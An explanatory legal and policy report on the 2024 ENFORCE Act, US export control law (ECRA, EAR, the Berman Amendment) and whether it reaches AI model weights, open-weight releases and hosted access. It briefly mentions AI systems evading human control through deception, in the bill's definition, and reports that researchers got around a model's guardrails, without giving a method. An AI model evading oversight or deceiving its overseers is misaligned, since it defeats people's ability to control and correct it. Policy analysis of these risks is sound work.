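# The ENFORCE Act and whether existing US export law reaches AI models

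## US export law and the origin of the ENFORCE Act

The *ENFORCE Act* (2024), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have given the Commerce Department express power to require licences for exporting certain artificial intelligence systems and for some work Americans do on such systems at home or abroad. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it as H.R. 8315 on 8 May 2024. The committee approved it 43 to 3 two weeks later, but it did not become law.

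The ENFORCE Act's sponsors said that the Commerce Department lacked clear authority over AI models. The department has since acted on such models twice without the bill. It wrote a control on their export in January 2025, and in June 2026 it ordered the AI developer Anthropic to seek licences for two of its models. These actions raise the question, which the bill would have settled, of whether the US government may use laws written before such models mattered to stop an American company from sending an AI model abroad or putting it online.

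Whether existing US export law reaches an AI model depends on how the company provides it. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company can send the weights to a foreign buyer, post them for anyone to download (which makes the model an open-weight model), or keep them on its own servers and let customers use the model through a website or programming interface. Under this last arrangement, called hosted access, customers receive the model's outputs but not its weights.

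### What counts as an export

The United States has several export control systems. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists separate authorities for weapons, nuclear materials and dual-use goods. An AI model would normally fall under the dual-use system. The U.S. Code defines dual-use items as those with civilian applications as well as military, terrorism, weapons or law-enforcement ones. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) governs this system, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

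ECRA applies to "items", which can be commodities, software or technology. The definition does not mention AI, but model weights seem to fall under software, technology or both, though neither category fits them exactly. A file of weights differs from an ordinary program because it does nothing until other software loads it. It is also not quite a blueprint, but the EAR defines technology broadly, as roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use something.

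Sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including electronically, is an export. The definition in the U.S. Code (2019) also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, because BIS treats it as an export to that person's own country. Releasing technology to an engineer in California on a work visa can therefore be an export. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the rule does not apply to releases to them. The rule also does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so its effect on AI companies depends on how model weights are classified. Releasing weights that count as technology triggers the rule, but releasing weights that resemble object code may not.

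Export law is harder to apply to hosted access. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, BIS has treated the sale of remote computing power as a service, not as an export of the computer or its software. When a customer in Shanghai queries a model in Virginia, the customer receives text and the model stays in Virginia.

Exporting an item that falls under the EAR does not always require a licence. The requirement depends on whether the item is on BIS's Commerce Control List, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Unlisted items can go to most buyers in most countries without a licence. In May 2024 the list had no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models.

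The regulations also generally exclude published information and software, meaning material that the owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution (15 C.F.R. 734.7). Posting on a public website is one way to publish. On an ordinary reading, an open-weight model therefore stops being subject to the EAR once it is released. But BIS can amend the exclusion, which is itself a regulation, and has already made exceptions for some published encryption software and for computer files that let a machine produce a gun.

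### Powers over people, new technologies and single companies

Most of ECRA concerns items. A shorter provision, 50 U.S.C. 4812(a)(2), concerns what Americans do, wherever they are and whether or not any controlled item changes hands. These US-person controls cover only activities that relate to certain subjects:

- nuclear explosive devices
- missiles
- chemical or biological weapons
- whole plants for chemical weapons precursors
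- foreign maritime nuclear projects
- foreign military, security or intelligence services

The last entry originally covered only military intelligence services, and Congress widened it in December 2022. AI is not on the list, but BIS has read the list broadly. In October 2022 it told Americans they needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories, on the ground that such chips could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. BIS might apply similar reasoning to advanced AI, though the further a rule moves from the listed subjects, the more grounds there are to challenge it.

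Congress wrote a separate procedure, section 1758 of ECRA, for technologies too new to appear on the control list. It directs the president to lead a regular interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already among the critical technologies that other regimes cover. The agencies must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, whether controls would slow its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. The public can then comment. Commerce must control each technology identified, at minimum by requiring a licence for countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

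In November 2018, BIS asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies, with AI near the top. Few controls on AI followed. A January 2020 rule covered a narrow product, software that trains neural networks to identify objects in satellite and aerial imagery. In June 2024, the law firm Fenwick wrote about the bill and noted that BIS had controlled some specific uses of AI but had not yet imposed broad controls.

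A second statute behind the export rules, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. It is the legal basis for most US sanctions. Presidents also used it to keep the export regulations in force for most of the years between 2001 and 2018, because the Export Administration Act of 1979 had lapsed.

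The Berman Amendment, which Congress added to IEEPA in 1988 and broadened in 1994, bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict trade in information or informational materials, whatever their format. Its examples include books, films, photographs and compact disks. The amendment makes an exception for material that the government controls for export under certain sections of the 1979 Act, but ECRA repealed most of that Act in 2018, so the exception now refers to provisions that are no longer in force. On its face, the amendment limits only the powers that IEEPA grants, and BIS now acts under ECRA. How far the amendment protects an AI model from export controls is therefore open to argument, as is whether a file of weights is informational material at all.

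BIS can also act without writing a public rule. Several provisions of the EAR allow it to notify a single company that a particular export now needs a licence because of the risk posed by its end use or end user. Exporters call this notice an "is informed" letter, and it binds the recipient at once. In August 2022 BIS sent such letters to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD about their most advanced AI processors, and it published general rules on such chips less than two months later. The letters let BIS act quickly, but some legislators worry that other companies may not learn of the restriction and that other agencies may have no say in it. *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*, from the Office of Senator Cramer, describes a later bill that would put the letters through interagency review and end each one after 60 days unless BIS published the underlying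 restriction.

### The sponsors' case

McCaul introduced the ENFORCE Act with John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House select committee on competition with China; Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on that committee; and Susan Wild, a Pennsylvania Democrat. Their argument began from the chip controls, which already let BIS keep advanced processors, and the tools for making them, out of China. In remarks accompanying the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024), McCaul praised BIS for revoking the licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell to the Chinese company Huawei, but said that BIS "lacks the clear legal authority" over AI systems.

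A House Foreign Affairs Committee summary of the bill gave two examples of the danger. A leading American AI company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence, and American researchers could join Chinese laboratories and help build systems capable of advancing bioweapons or hacking American infrastructure. In both cases, according to the summary, there was "no way for BIS to respond".

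In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Bill to Stop Adversaries from Gaining Access* (2024), Krishnamoorthi also said that national security agencies lacked the authority they needed to keep the Chinese Communist Party, its military and the companies they control from acquiring AI systems that could aid cyberattacks. His claim that the authority was missing, rather than merely unclear, is much stronger than McCaul's, and the law in May 2024 does not support it very well.

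The sponsors were right that a company could, in most cases, have sold a model's weights to a Chinese buyer without a licence, because BIS had not put weights on its control list. That does not show that BIS lacked the power to list them or to require a licence by letter. The sponsors had a stronger case about researchers. US-person controls do not obviously reach an American who joins a commercial laboratory in Beijing without bringing any controlled item or technology, unless the work relates to one of the listed weapons or to a foreign military, security or intelligence service.

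Law firms disagreed at the time about how large the gap was. Fenwick's *Bipartisan Group Introduces Legislation to Control Exports of AI Systems* calls it a "perceived gap", arguing that ECRA already lets BIS identify and regulate emerging technologies. Snell & Wilmer's *The ENFORCE Act* says that without the bill, BIS "arguably lacks the authority to regulate AI systems". For closed models, Fenwick's view is more convincing than Snell & Wilmer's because ECRA defines "item" so broadly.

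Reuters' *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports* (2024) gives a more practical reason for the bill than its sponsors did. It reported that Biden administration officials had given input on the bill, and that the aim was to protect any future AI export rules from legal challenge. Reuters had reported the same week that the administration had preliminary plans to control exports of the most advanced proprietary models. Officials already planning such controls presumably thought they had some power to impose them, and wanted Congress to remove any doubt.

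Challengers to an export rule have fewer legal arguments than most people who sue the government. The U.S. Code exempts BIS's actions under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to take public comments on their rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary ones. A company could still argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under ECRA. An express grant of power over AI systems would have defeated most versions of the argument about authority. It would have helped less against a constitutional challenge, because a statute cannot override the First Amendment.

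Reuters also reported that existing law made it much harder for Commerce to regulate open models, which anyone can download, and that the bill would remove IEEPA's barriers to doing so. This mattered in 2024 because Chinese developers were relying heavily on Western open models, above all Meta's Llama series. In March of that year, Chinese state media quoted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research laboratory, as stating that most homegrown Chinese models were built on Llama.

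McCaul described the bill differently, telling the committee that BIS could write controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models". The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The bill as introduced had no exemption for open-weight models, and its section on IEEPA would have served little purpose for AI if the sponsors had only closed systems in mind. Civil liberties and industry groups made this one of their main objections.

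The sponsors stressed that the bill would be narrow and would permit BIS to act without requiring it to. The House Select Committee on the CCP added that it would give BIS no authority over existing systems, or over advanced ones that did not threaten national security. The text gives some support to the claim about advanced systems, since it confined the new powers to systems that pose a serious risk. But nothing in the bill as introduced exempted models already on the market.

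### The bill in Congress

The committee first planned to debate and amend the bill on 16 May, eight days after its introduction, according to *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), a letter to the committee's leaders from SIIA, the software industry's trade association. The committee met on 22 May instead, amended the bill and approved it 43 to 3.

LegiScan's *US HB8315* lists twelve sponsors for the bill, eight Republicans and four Democrats, including Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat. McCaul also cited an industry poll in which 64 percent of respondents backed the bill's main provisions, though the published remarks do not identify the pollster. The committee vote is the last action on LegiScan's record, and the full House never voted on H.R. 8315. The legislative tracker Open States shows that the Congressional Budget Office prepared a cost estimate for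 the bill.

Supporters tried another route in June 2024, when they sought to attach the text to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members often try to use it to pass measures that might not get a vote of their own. Members had filed more than a thousand amendments by the time the House Rules Committee issued *House Report 118-551* (2024), which allowed only those on its printed list to come to the floor. The defence law that Congress enacted that December did not include the ENFORCE Act.

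H.R. 8315 expired with the 118th Congress in January 2025, and AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes it as defunct. It does not appear to have been revived since. Other bills with the same acronym, including one on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, do not concern exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has continued to work on export controls. Its record of votes (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) shows that in April 2026 it approved a bill to require a review of market competition when companies apply for certain export licences, by 44 votes to 0, and another to modernise BIS's computer systems, by 39 to 5.

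## What the bill would have changed in the law

Under the text that the U.S. Congress published in May 2024, the ENFORCE Act would have provided that the president "may" require licences for certain AI systems. The Act itself would not have imposed any controls, so American companies could have kept selling their models as before until BIS issued a rule or sent a letter. The bill had five short sections: the title, three amendments to ECRA (on definitions, US persons and licences), and one amendment to IEEPA.

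### Which AI systems the bill covered

Section 2 of the bill would have amended ECRA to define an AI system as any software or hardware implementation of AI, including model weights and any other numerical parameters associated with it.

The bill would have ended any argument over whether BIS can require export licenses for model weights, but it would not have settled whether weights are software or technology, a distinction on which the deemed-export rule depends. BIS later classified certain weights as technology. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the entry that BIS created for them in January 2025, 4E091, in which the letter E marks the control list's technology group.

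The new powers applied to "covered" AI systems, a term that the bill defined twice. An interim definition would have taken effect at once. It covered systems that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security and foreign policy, and it gave three examples of how a system might do so:

- making it substantially easier for experts or non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
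- enabling cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The drafters took most of this from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which used nearly the same examples to define a "dual-use foundation model". Most of their changes widened the definition. The bill dropped the order's minimum size of tens of billions of parameters. The order included models that someone could "easily" modify to show the dangerous capabilities, and the bill changed "easily" to "foreseeably".

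The definition set no limit on how much work the modification could take or who could do it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further on new data. A fairly harmless open-weight model might therefore have met the definition because of what someone else could foreseeably turn it into. A system also qualified if it could reasonably be expected to show the capabilities, for instance because it performed as well as a model in which they had emerged unexpectedly. Test results from one developer's model could therefore have made a competitor's model a covered system.

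A model with the underlying capability met this definition even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. This would have mattered in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the order to Anthropic followed a warning that researchers had found a way around its models' guardrails.

The bill would have given Commerce 365 days to replace the interim definition with a regulation, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. If Commerce missed the deadline, the interim definition would have stayed in force. Commerce would have had to consider "technical and non-technical factors", including those that would best promote national security. But the final definition would not have had to keep the serious-risk test, which made the bill as narrow as its sponsors said it was.

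The bill would also have let BIS control a covered system without applying the test that section 1758 of ECRA sets for emerging technologies, which covers, among other things, whether controls would be effective. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, a student note in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that this is why agencies have imposed so few. ECRA's general policy would still have applied, including its instruction that the government consider the effect on the US economy and its caution that unilateral controls are less effective on items widely available from foreign sources.

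### US-person controls and licences

Section 3 of the bill would have amended section 1753 of ECRA, which contains the short list of weapons and foreign services subject to US-person controls. A new sentence would have let the president also control what Americans do in relation to "specific covered artificial intelligence systems". The power would also have covered any emerging or foundational technology that agencies identify under section 1758, so the bill reached well beyond AI.

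ECRA's definition of a US person covers citizens, permanent residents, refugees, American companies and any person in the United States. A Chinese student in Boston would therefore have been a US person under these controls but still a foreign person under the deemed-export rule.

The drafters modelled the licence requirement in section 4 on section 1754(d) of ECRA, which requires Americans to get a licence to export or support nuclear explosive devices, missiles and certain other weapons items. Section 4's export clause would have let the president require a licence to send a covered AI system abroad or transfer it within a foreign country, "including items that are not subject to control under this subchapter". Its support clause would have done the same for "other activities that may support" the design, development, production, use, operation or maintenance of such a system, and for related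 services.

The phrase about items "not subject to control" already appears in section 1754(d), where it lets the government stop an American from supplying a missile part that has no other connection to US jurisdiction. Applied to AI, the phrase would have covered systems made abroad, and probably also software that the EAR exclude because it is published. The point about published software is an inference, since the bill never mentions publication.

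The support clause did not require the customer to be foreign. Read literally, it would have let BIS require a licence from an American company running a covered model for users in Ohio. A court would probably have read it more narrowly, because ECRA's stated purposes all concern exports and threats from abroad.

In some respects the AI powers were weaker than the weapons controls they copied. The president "shall" require licences for the weapons items, and Commerce must refuse any application that would contribute materially to one. The refusal rule refers only to the weapons items, so it would not have applied to AI. But section 1754(e) lets Commerce notify individual Americans that an activity under subsection (d) needs a licence. Because the drafters put the AI powers in subsection (d), BIS could have sent these notices to AI companies and researchers, even though the bill did not mention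 them. Anyone who wilfully breaks an ECRA licence requirement faces up to 20 years in prison.

### The Berman Amendment and the June 2024 version

Section 5 would have changed the Berman Amendment, the part of section 203(b) of IEEPA that limits restrictions on informational materials. By its terms, that limit applies only to IEEPA, but two provisions of ECRA extend it to BIS. Section 1754(b), as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2018), bars BIS from using ECRA to control any item that section 203(b) protects from regulation. For emerging technologies, section 1758(b)(4)(A), as codified, also bars Commerce from controlling technology "described in" section 203(b), or technology whose export another law forbids it to regulate. If model weights are informational materials, ECRA therefore gives BIS no power to require licenses for their export unless an exception applies.

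The exception for materials controlled under the 1979 Act is of little use to BIS because Congress has repealed both sections it cites, as notes in the U.S. Code show. Read literally, the protection for informational materials is therefore wider than it was before ECRA.

Section 5 would have replaced the outdated references with a reference to section 1754 of ECRA. This would have broadened the exception, although the House Foreign Affairs Committee summary described it as "updating" the law. The old exception covered all of the 1979 Act's national security controls, but it covered foreign policy controls only to the extent that they promoted nonproliferation or counter-terrorism. The new one would have covered every export control under section 1754.

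The bill would also have made the two statutes circular. Section 1754(b) bars BIS from controlling anything IEEPA protects, but the bill would have removed IEEPA's protection from anything BIS controls under section 1754. The government would presumably have argued that the protection ended once BIS imposed a control. A challenger could have replied that BIS had no power to impose the control in the first place, and that section 5 affected only the president's powers under IEEPA.

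The sponsors dropped section 5 from the version they offered in June 2024 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Akin Gump's *House Armed Services Approves FY25 NDAA with AI Provisions* listed the amendment among the key ones awaiting the full House. The amendment put five-year limits on the new powers, required wider consultation and called for a report on the Chinese military's use of American models. It changed section 1758(b)(4)(A) of ECRA instead of amending IEEPA. It kept that section's bar on controls that another law prohibits, but deleted the bar on controlling technology described in section 203(b) of IEEPA.

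The deletion would probably have achieved little. Section 1754(b) still contained the same bar, and because that section is itself a law prohibiting such controls, the surviving half of the exception would have restored the protection. Government lawyers could have relied on the courts' presumption that Congress intends an amendment to have a real effect, but they would have had trouble overcoming the plain words of section 1754(b), which neither version of the bill changed. On informational materials, the June version therefore offered BIS less than the original did.

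It is unclear whether the sponsors' June text is the version the committee approved in May or a further revision. LegiScan records that the committee amended the bill, but carries only the introduced text.

### Four transactions under the old law and the bill

Suppose an American company has built a closed model that can find and exploit software weaknesses, and the model meets the bill's interim definition. The table shows how the law in May 2024 and the bill as introduced would have treated four things the company might do.

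| What the company does | Law in May 2024 | Bill as introduced | Basis for the answer on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the weights to a Chinese firm | No licence needed, unless the buyer, the end use or a BIS letter triggers a requirement | BIS may require a licence under the export clause | Stated in the text |
| Posts the weights online | Generally outside the EAR once published | BIS may require a licence under the export clause, if section 5 removes IEEPA's protection or the weights never had it | Inferred |
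| Offers hosted access to customers abroad | A service and not an export, on BIS's published opinions | BIS may require a licence under the support clause | Inferred |
| Has an American engineer advise a foreign laboratory | No licence needed, unless the work involves controlled technology, a listed weapon or a foreign military, security or intelligence service | BIS may require a licence under section 3 and the support clause | Stated in the text, if the laboratory's own system qualifies as covered |

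For the sale to the Chinese firm, the bill would have done more to save BIS work than to give it a new power. BIS could already have added weights to its control list, as it did in January 2025, or designated the technology under section 1758. Designation would have obliged Commerce to require licences for China, with exceptions, such as when an American company sells a finished item that it generally makes available to its customers. The ENFORCE Act had no such exception.

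It is least certain whether the bill would have covered posting weights publicly. The export clause would have had to treat an upload as an export, apply to material that the regulations exclude, and override section 1754(b) if weights are informational materials. The June version would not have removed the section 1754(b) obstacle. The main dispute over the bill became whether BIS would have used the power to stop open releases and whether the First Amendment would have allowed it.

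The bill's text mentions neither the cloud nor remote access, so any authority it gave BIS over cloud access would have been implicit. The support clause probably covered hosted access, because a company that runs a model for a foreign customer is plainly supporting the model's "use" and "operation". City Journal's *Keeping American AI on the Cutting Edge*, an article in support of the bill, says instead that the bill would have given BIS "explicit authority" over cloud access. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Lawler offered in June 2026 in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, does address the subject expressly. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction "through a network connection".

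The bill would have made the clearest difference to the engineer. Its definition of a covered system did not require American origin, so it could include a model that a Chinese laboratory had designed and trained itself. The committee's summary suggested that BIS might require American laboratories to carry out security checks before collaborating with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. BIS could already have regulated some of that collaboration, because the list in the current U.S. Code includes foreign military services. The bill would have added power over Americans working with civilian laboratories.

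### What a request for power proves

People who asked Congress for the ENFORCE Act may have believed that BIS had no power over AI models, that its power was doubtful, or that it had the power but needed protection from lawsuits. The committee's summary supports the first two views, since it cites unclear authority in one place and no power to respond in another. Snell & Wilmer took the second view, and the administration officials who gave input on the bill seem to have held the third.

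Fenwick and Cremean both base their support for the third reading on the statute itself. Cremean argues that policymakers deliberately drafted ECRA broadly to leave agencies room for interpretation, and that it already covers many AI-related sales. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, likewise treats ECRA as the authority that BIS used in June 2026. These arguments give little support to the third reading in the case of the engineer at a civilian laboratory. There the statute contains a list that does not include AI, so the first reading is best.

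US courts rarely treat a request for legislation as an admission that an agency lacks power. In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the immigration service had asked Congress to exempt its deportation hearings from a procedural law that it said did not apply to them. The Supreme Court ruled against the service but refused to treat the request as evidence against it, reasoning that agencies should feel free to seek legislation that would prevent litigation. In *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968), the Federal Communications Commission had repeatedly asked Congress for authority over cable television without getting it, but the Court still upheld its power to regulate cable. The Court reasoned that the requests reflected uncertainty about the law and an understandable wish for more detailed guidance.

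A bill's failure is also weak evidence of what existing law covers. The Supreme Court said in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990) that "several equally tenable inferences" can follow when Congress does not act, including that existing law already contains what the bill proposed. It said in *Solid Waste Agency v. Army Corps of Engineers* (2001) that legislators propose and reject bills for any number of reasons.

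The best precedents for a company challenging BIS are cases in which failed bills were part of a longer history. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco. Congress had rejected several bills to give the agency that power, but the Court said it was relying instead on the tobacco laws that Congress had passed while the agency repeatedly stated that it lacked jurisdiction. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court did count Congress's repeated rejection of similar programmes among its reasons for doubting that the Environmental Protection Agency could reshape electricity generation under an old statute. The ENFORCE Act has no comparable history. A committee approved it by a wide margin and the full House never voted on it, so it is hard to say that Congress rejected it.

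The same reasoning applies to the Remote Access Security Act. Mayer Brown argues that this pending bill shows that lawmakers think BIS needs more authority to regulate remote access. After *Southwestern Cable*, a court would probably give that argument little weight. The three advisory opinions on remote access that BIS issued between 2009 and 2014 are better evidence for the firm, because in them BIS was interpreting rules already in force.

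## The dispute over open weights and free speech

If an American developer published the weights of a capable model online, anyone in China could download them. A rule requiring a licence to send the model to China would therefore, in practice, require a licence to post it online at all. In remarks published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McCaul said that BIS could use the bill to control closed systems without affecting open ones.

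BIS could have written a rule that did not cover open models, but the bill text that Congress published did not exempt them. Developers would have had to rely on BIS's restraint under that administration and every later one.

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. McCaul responded that the ENFORCE Act was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands", according to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, which says the bill "could effectively prohibit" open-weight releases by American developers. Llama's weights were free to download, so controls on closed systems alone would not have affected those researchers.

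### The civil liberties objection and the supporters' reply

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) wrote to the committee on 21 May, the day before the vote. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New America's Open Technology Institute also signed the letter. The groups warned that the bill would let Commerce "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems, and that such a ban would make it harder for outsiders to check models for discrimination and for scientists to build on each other's work.

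The groups' main complaint about the text was that its definition of a covered system had no clear limit. They were right, because the words "such as by" made the three dangers it listed only examples. BIS could have covered a model for a quite different reason, such as its usefulness for surveillance. The sponsors replied in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) that the bill "only expands BIS's authorities" and so left the bureau free to fit its controls to the risk. That gives some reassurance about how BIS would have behaved, but it is little help to a developer who has to decide today whether publishing a model is lawful.

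The groups also doubted that the existing exclusion for published software would protect open models. The exclusion covers material that people may pass on without restriction, but developers often attach conditions to the weights they release, such as allowing only research or prohibiting harmful uses. The groups therefore asked in their letter for language, in the bill or in a committee report, instructing BIS to make sure the exclusion covered "open" AI systems. They did not ask the committee to reject the bill. Their request was modest, perhaps too modest, since a committee report does not bind an agency and only a statutory exemption would have stopped BIS from changing its mind.

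Uncertainty alone might have discouraged releases. WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee* quotes Tobias Mann of The Register, who thought developers might fear "hot water" if a Chinese national downloaded a model they had uploaded. Developers could try to avoid this by checking the identity of everyone who asks for a copy, but a later article in Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the open access that makes these models useful.

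Supporters outside Congress thought these fears misplaced. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, stressed in *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) that the bill imposed no controls itself and "merely resolves" that BIS's authority extends to the weights of covered systems. The think tank wanted this settled because a neural network's abilities lie in its weights, which are a long list of numbers and do not look much like traditional software. But "merely resolves" understates the bill, which would also have created a new power over American researchers. The article also describes the controls as applying to "foreign entities of concern", a limit that is not in the bill.

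The Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter* (2024), sent to congressional leaders on 18 September, addressed open models. Its signatories, who included staff of Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Progress, called themselves supporters of open-source AI and said they would not back a bill that undermined it. They called the worry that the ENFORCE Act would do so "unfounded" and gave two reasons.

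One argument was that BIS already exempts open-source technology and does not treat publication as an export. This fairly described the regulations in 2024, but the bill would have given BIS power over items that the regulations leave out. The other was that nobody would develop and specialise open-source systems for purposes such as hypersonic missiles or bioweapons. But the bill's definition would also have covered general-purpose models that performed well enough at dangerous tasks. Such models have since appeared. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) notes that between June and August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed models whose biological expertise frequently exceeded that of human experts.

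The Foundation for American Innovation and its co-signatories also endorsed a distinction between "publicly available" models and "certain licensed advanced open-source models", but did not explain it. If the second group means models whose weights developers release with conditions attached, the supporters were willing to accept controls on some models that the ACLU wanted BIS to leave alone. They urged the House and then the Senate to pass the bill, without requesting amendments, and asked the Senate to approve the Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House the week before.

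### Whether licensing would have worked

The trade association SIIA asked the committee not to advance the bill. It argued that licensing is a poor fit for AI models because they are "constantly learning and adapting", whereas traditional software has finished versions. This is mostly wrong, because a model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it again. But developers often release new versions and customers fine-tune them, so BIS would have had to decide when a changed model needed a new licence.

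SIIA's point about measurement was better. In May 2024 there were no agreed tests for the dangers the bill described, so BIS would have been licensing models based on risks that nobody could measure reliably. SIIA also noted that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel Congress had set up, had recommended in 2020 and 2021 that the government control chips and chipmaking equipment rather than models.

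As an alternative, SIIA proposed allowing time for the reporting process in President Biden's executive order on AI to work. Under the order, developers of the most powerful models told the government about their training and safety tests. SIIA also wanted the new US AI Safety Institute to review those models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the same month the bill expired. If the committee chose to proceed with the bill, SIIA asked that the House Judiciary Committee examine it too, arguing that copyright protects AI models.

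The association argued on commercial grounds that licensing would delay American releases and let foreign firms get ahead. The supporters drew the opposite lesson from other industries. In their September letter, they pointed out that the United States leads in satellites and advanced chips, which it controls fairly strictly, and has lost ground in solar panels and electric vehicles, which it has sold to China with few limits. Satellites fit this argument poorly, because Congress let the government loosen controls on commercial satellites in December 2012 after American manufacturers had complained for years of losing sales to foreign rivals. Neither side's list of industries shows that export policy caused the outcome.

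Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, doubted that controls on closed models would give the United States the advantage it wanted over China. He told Axios in May 2024 that tracking where the software went would be too difficult, and that tighter controls would hurt companies like OpenAI while helping open-source ones like Meta leap ahead. He was discussing the Biden administration's plans for closed models, not the bill's wording, but his point makes McCaul's assurance look less attractive. A control that left open models alone would have put closed developers at a disadvantage, and Chinese laboratories could have kept downloading Llama.

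BIS can track exports more easily when a company knowingly sells its weights. The Foundation for American Innovation expected the most advanced models to cost billions of dollars, which would leave BIS with only a few sellers to watch. It also acknowledged that such models would be "essentially costless to move across borders", so a licence requirement would do little to stop theft or keep a buyer from passing the file on.

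The dispute over open models continued after the bill. In June 2026, a week after the government's order to Anthropic, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and the technology writer Kevin Xu, warned that future regulation might ban open-source AI, perhaps by accident. It does not mention the ENFORCE Act, but the ACLU had raised the same fear about that bill. Lambert and Xu argue that open-weight models are the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI for startups and universities that cannot afford those companies' prices. They add that American startups already use Chinese open models every day, and that American restrictions would push the rest of the world towards those models too. The use of Chinese models supports SIIA's view that foreign developers can fill a gap left by American controls, though these models became popular without any American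 control on open releases.

Lambert and Xu are less convincing on safety. They rely on the open-source maxim that with enough people looking, every bug is easy to find. But nobody can read billions of parameters and find a dangerous capability the way a programmer can read source code and find a bug. Open weights do let outsiders test a model and retrain it to behave better, but they also let others strip out its safeguards. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter published in July, draws a similar parallel with the open-source software that most of the internet now runs on.

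### Whether model weights are speech

Congress can amend ECRA and the Berman Amendment, but it cannot settle by statute whether the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. A court would first decide whether publishing them is expression and, if so, how closely to examine the restriction. Courts rarely uphold laws aimed at a message. They apply an easier test, called intermediate scrutiny, to laws aimed at something else, such as what a program does. Under that test, the government must show that the law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get official permission before they publish.

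The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export strong encryption software and treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish its source code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other. They held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not provide for court review.

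*Bernstein*, often cited as having established that code is speech, was a narrow ruling and has no binding force today. The panel wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and it did not decide whether the Constitution protects object code. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any rehearing took place.

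*Junger v. Daley* (2000), the case the ACLU relied on, remains good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it applied intermediate scrutiny and noted that national security might justify restrictions. It did not strike down the licensing rules but sent the case back to the trial court, partly because those rules had changed.

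Other courts sided with the government. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a trial court in Washington dismissed a challenge to the requirement for a licence to export a disk of encryption code, although the State Department let anyone export the same code printed in a book. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

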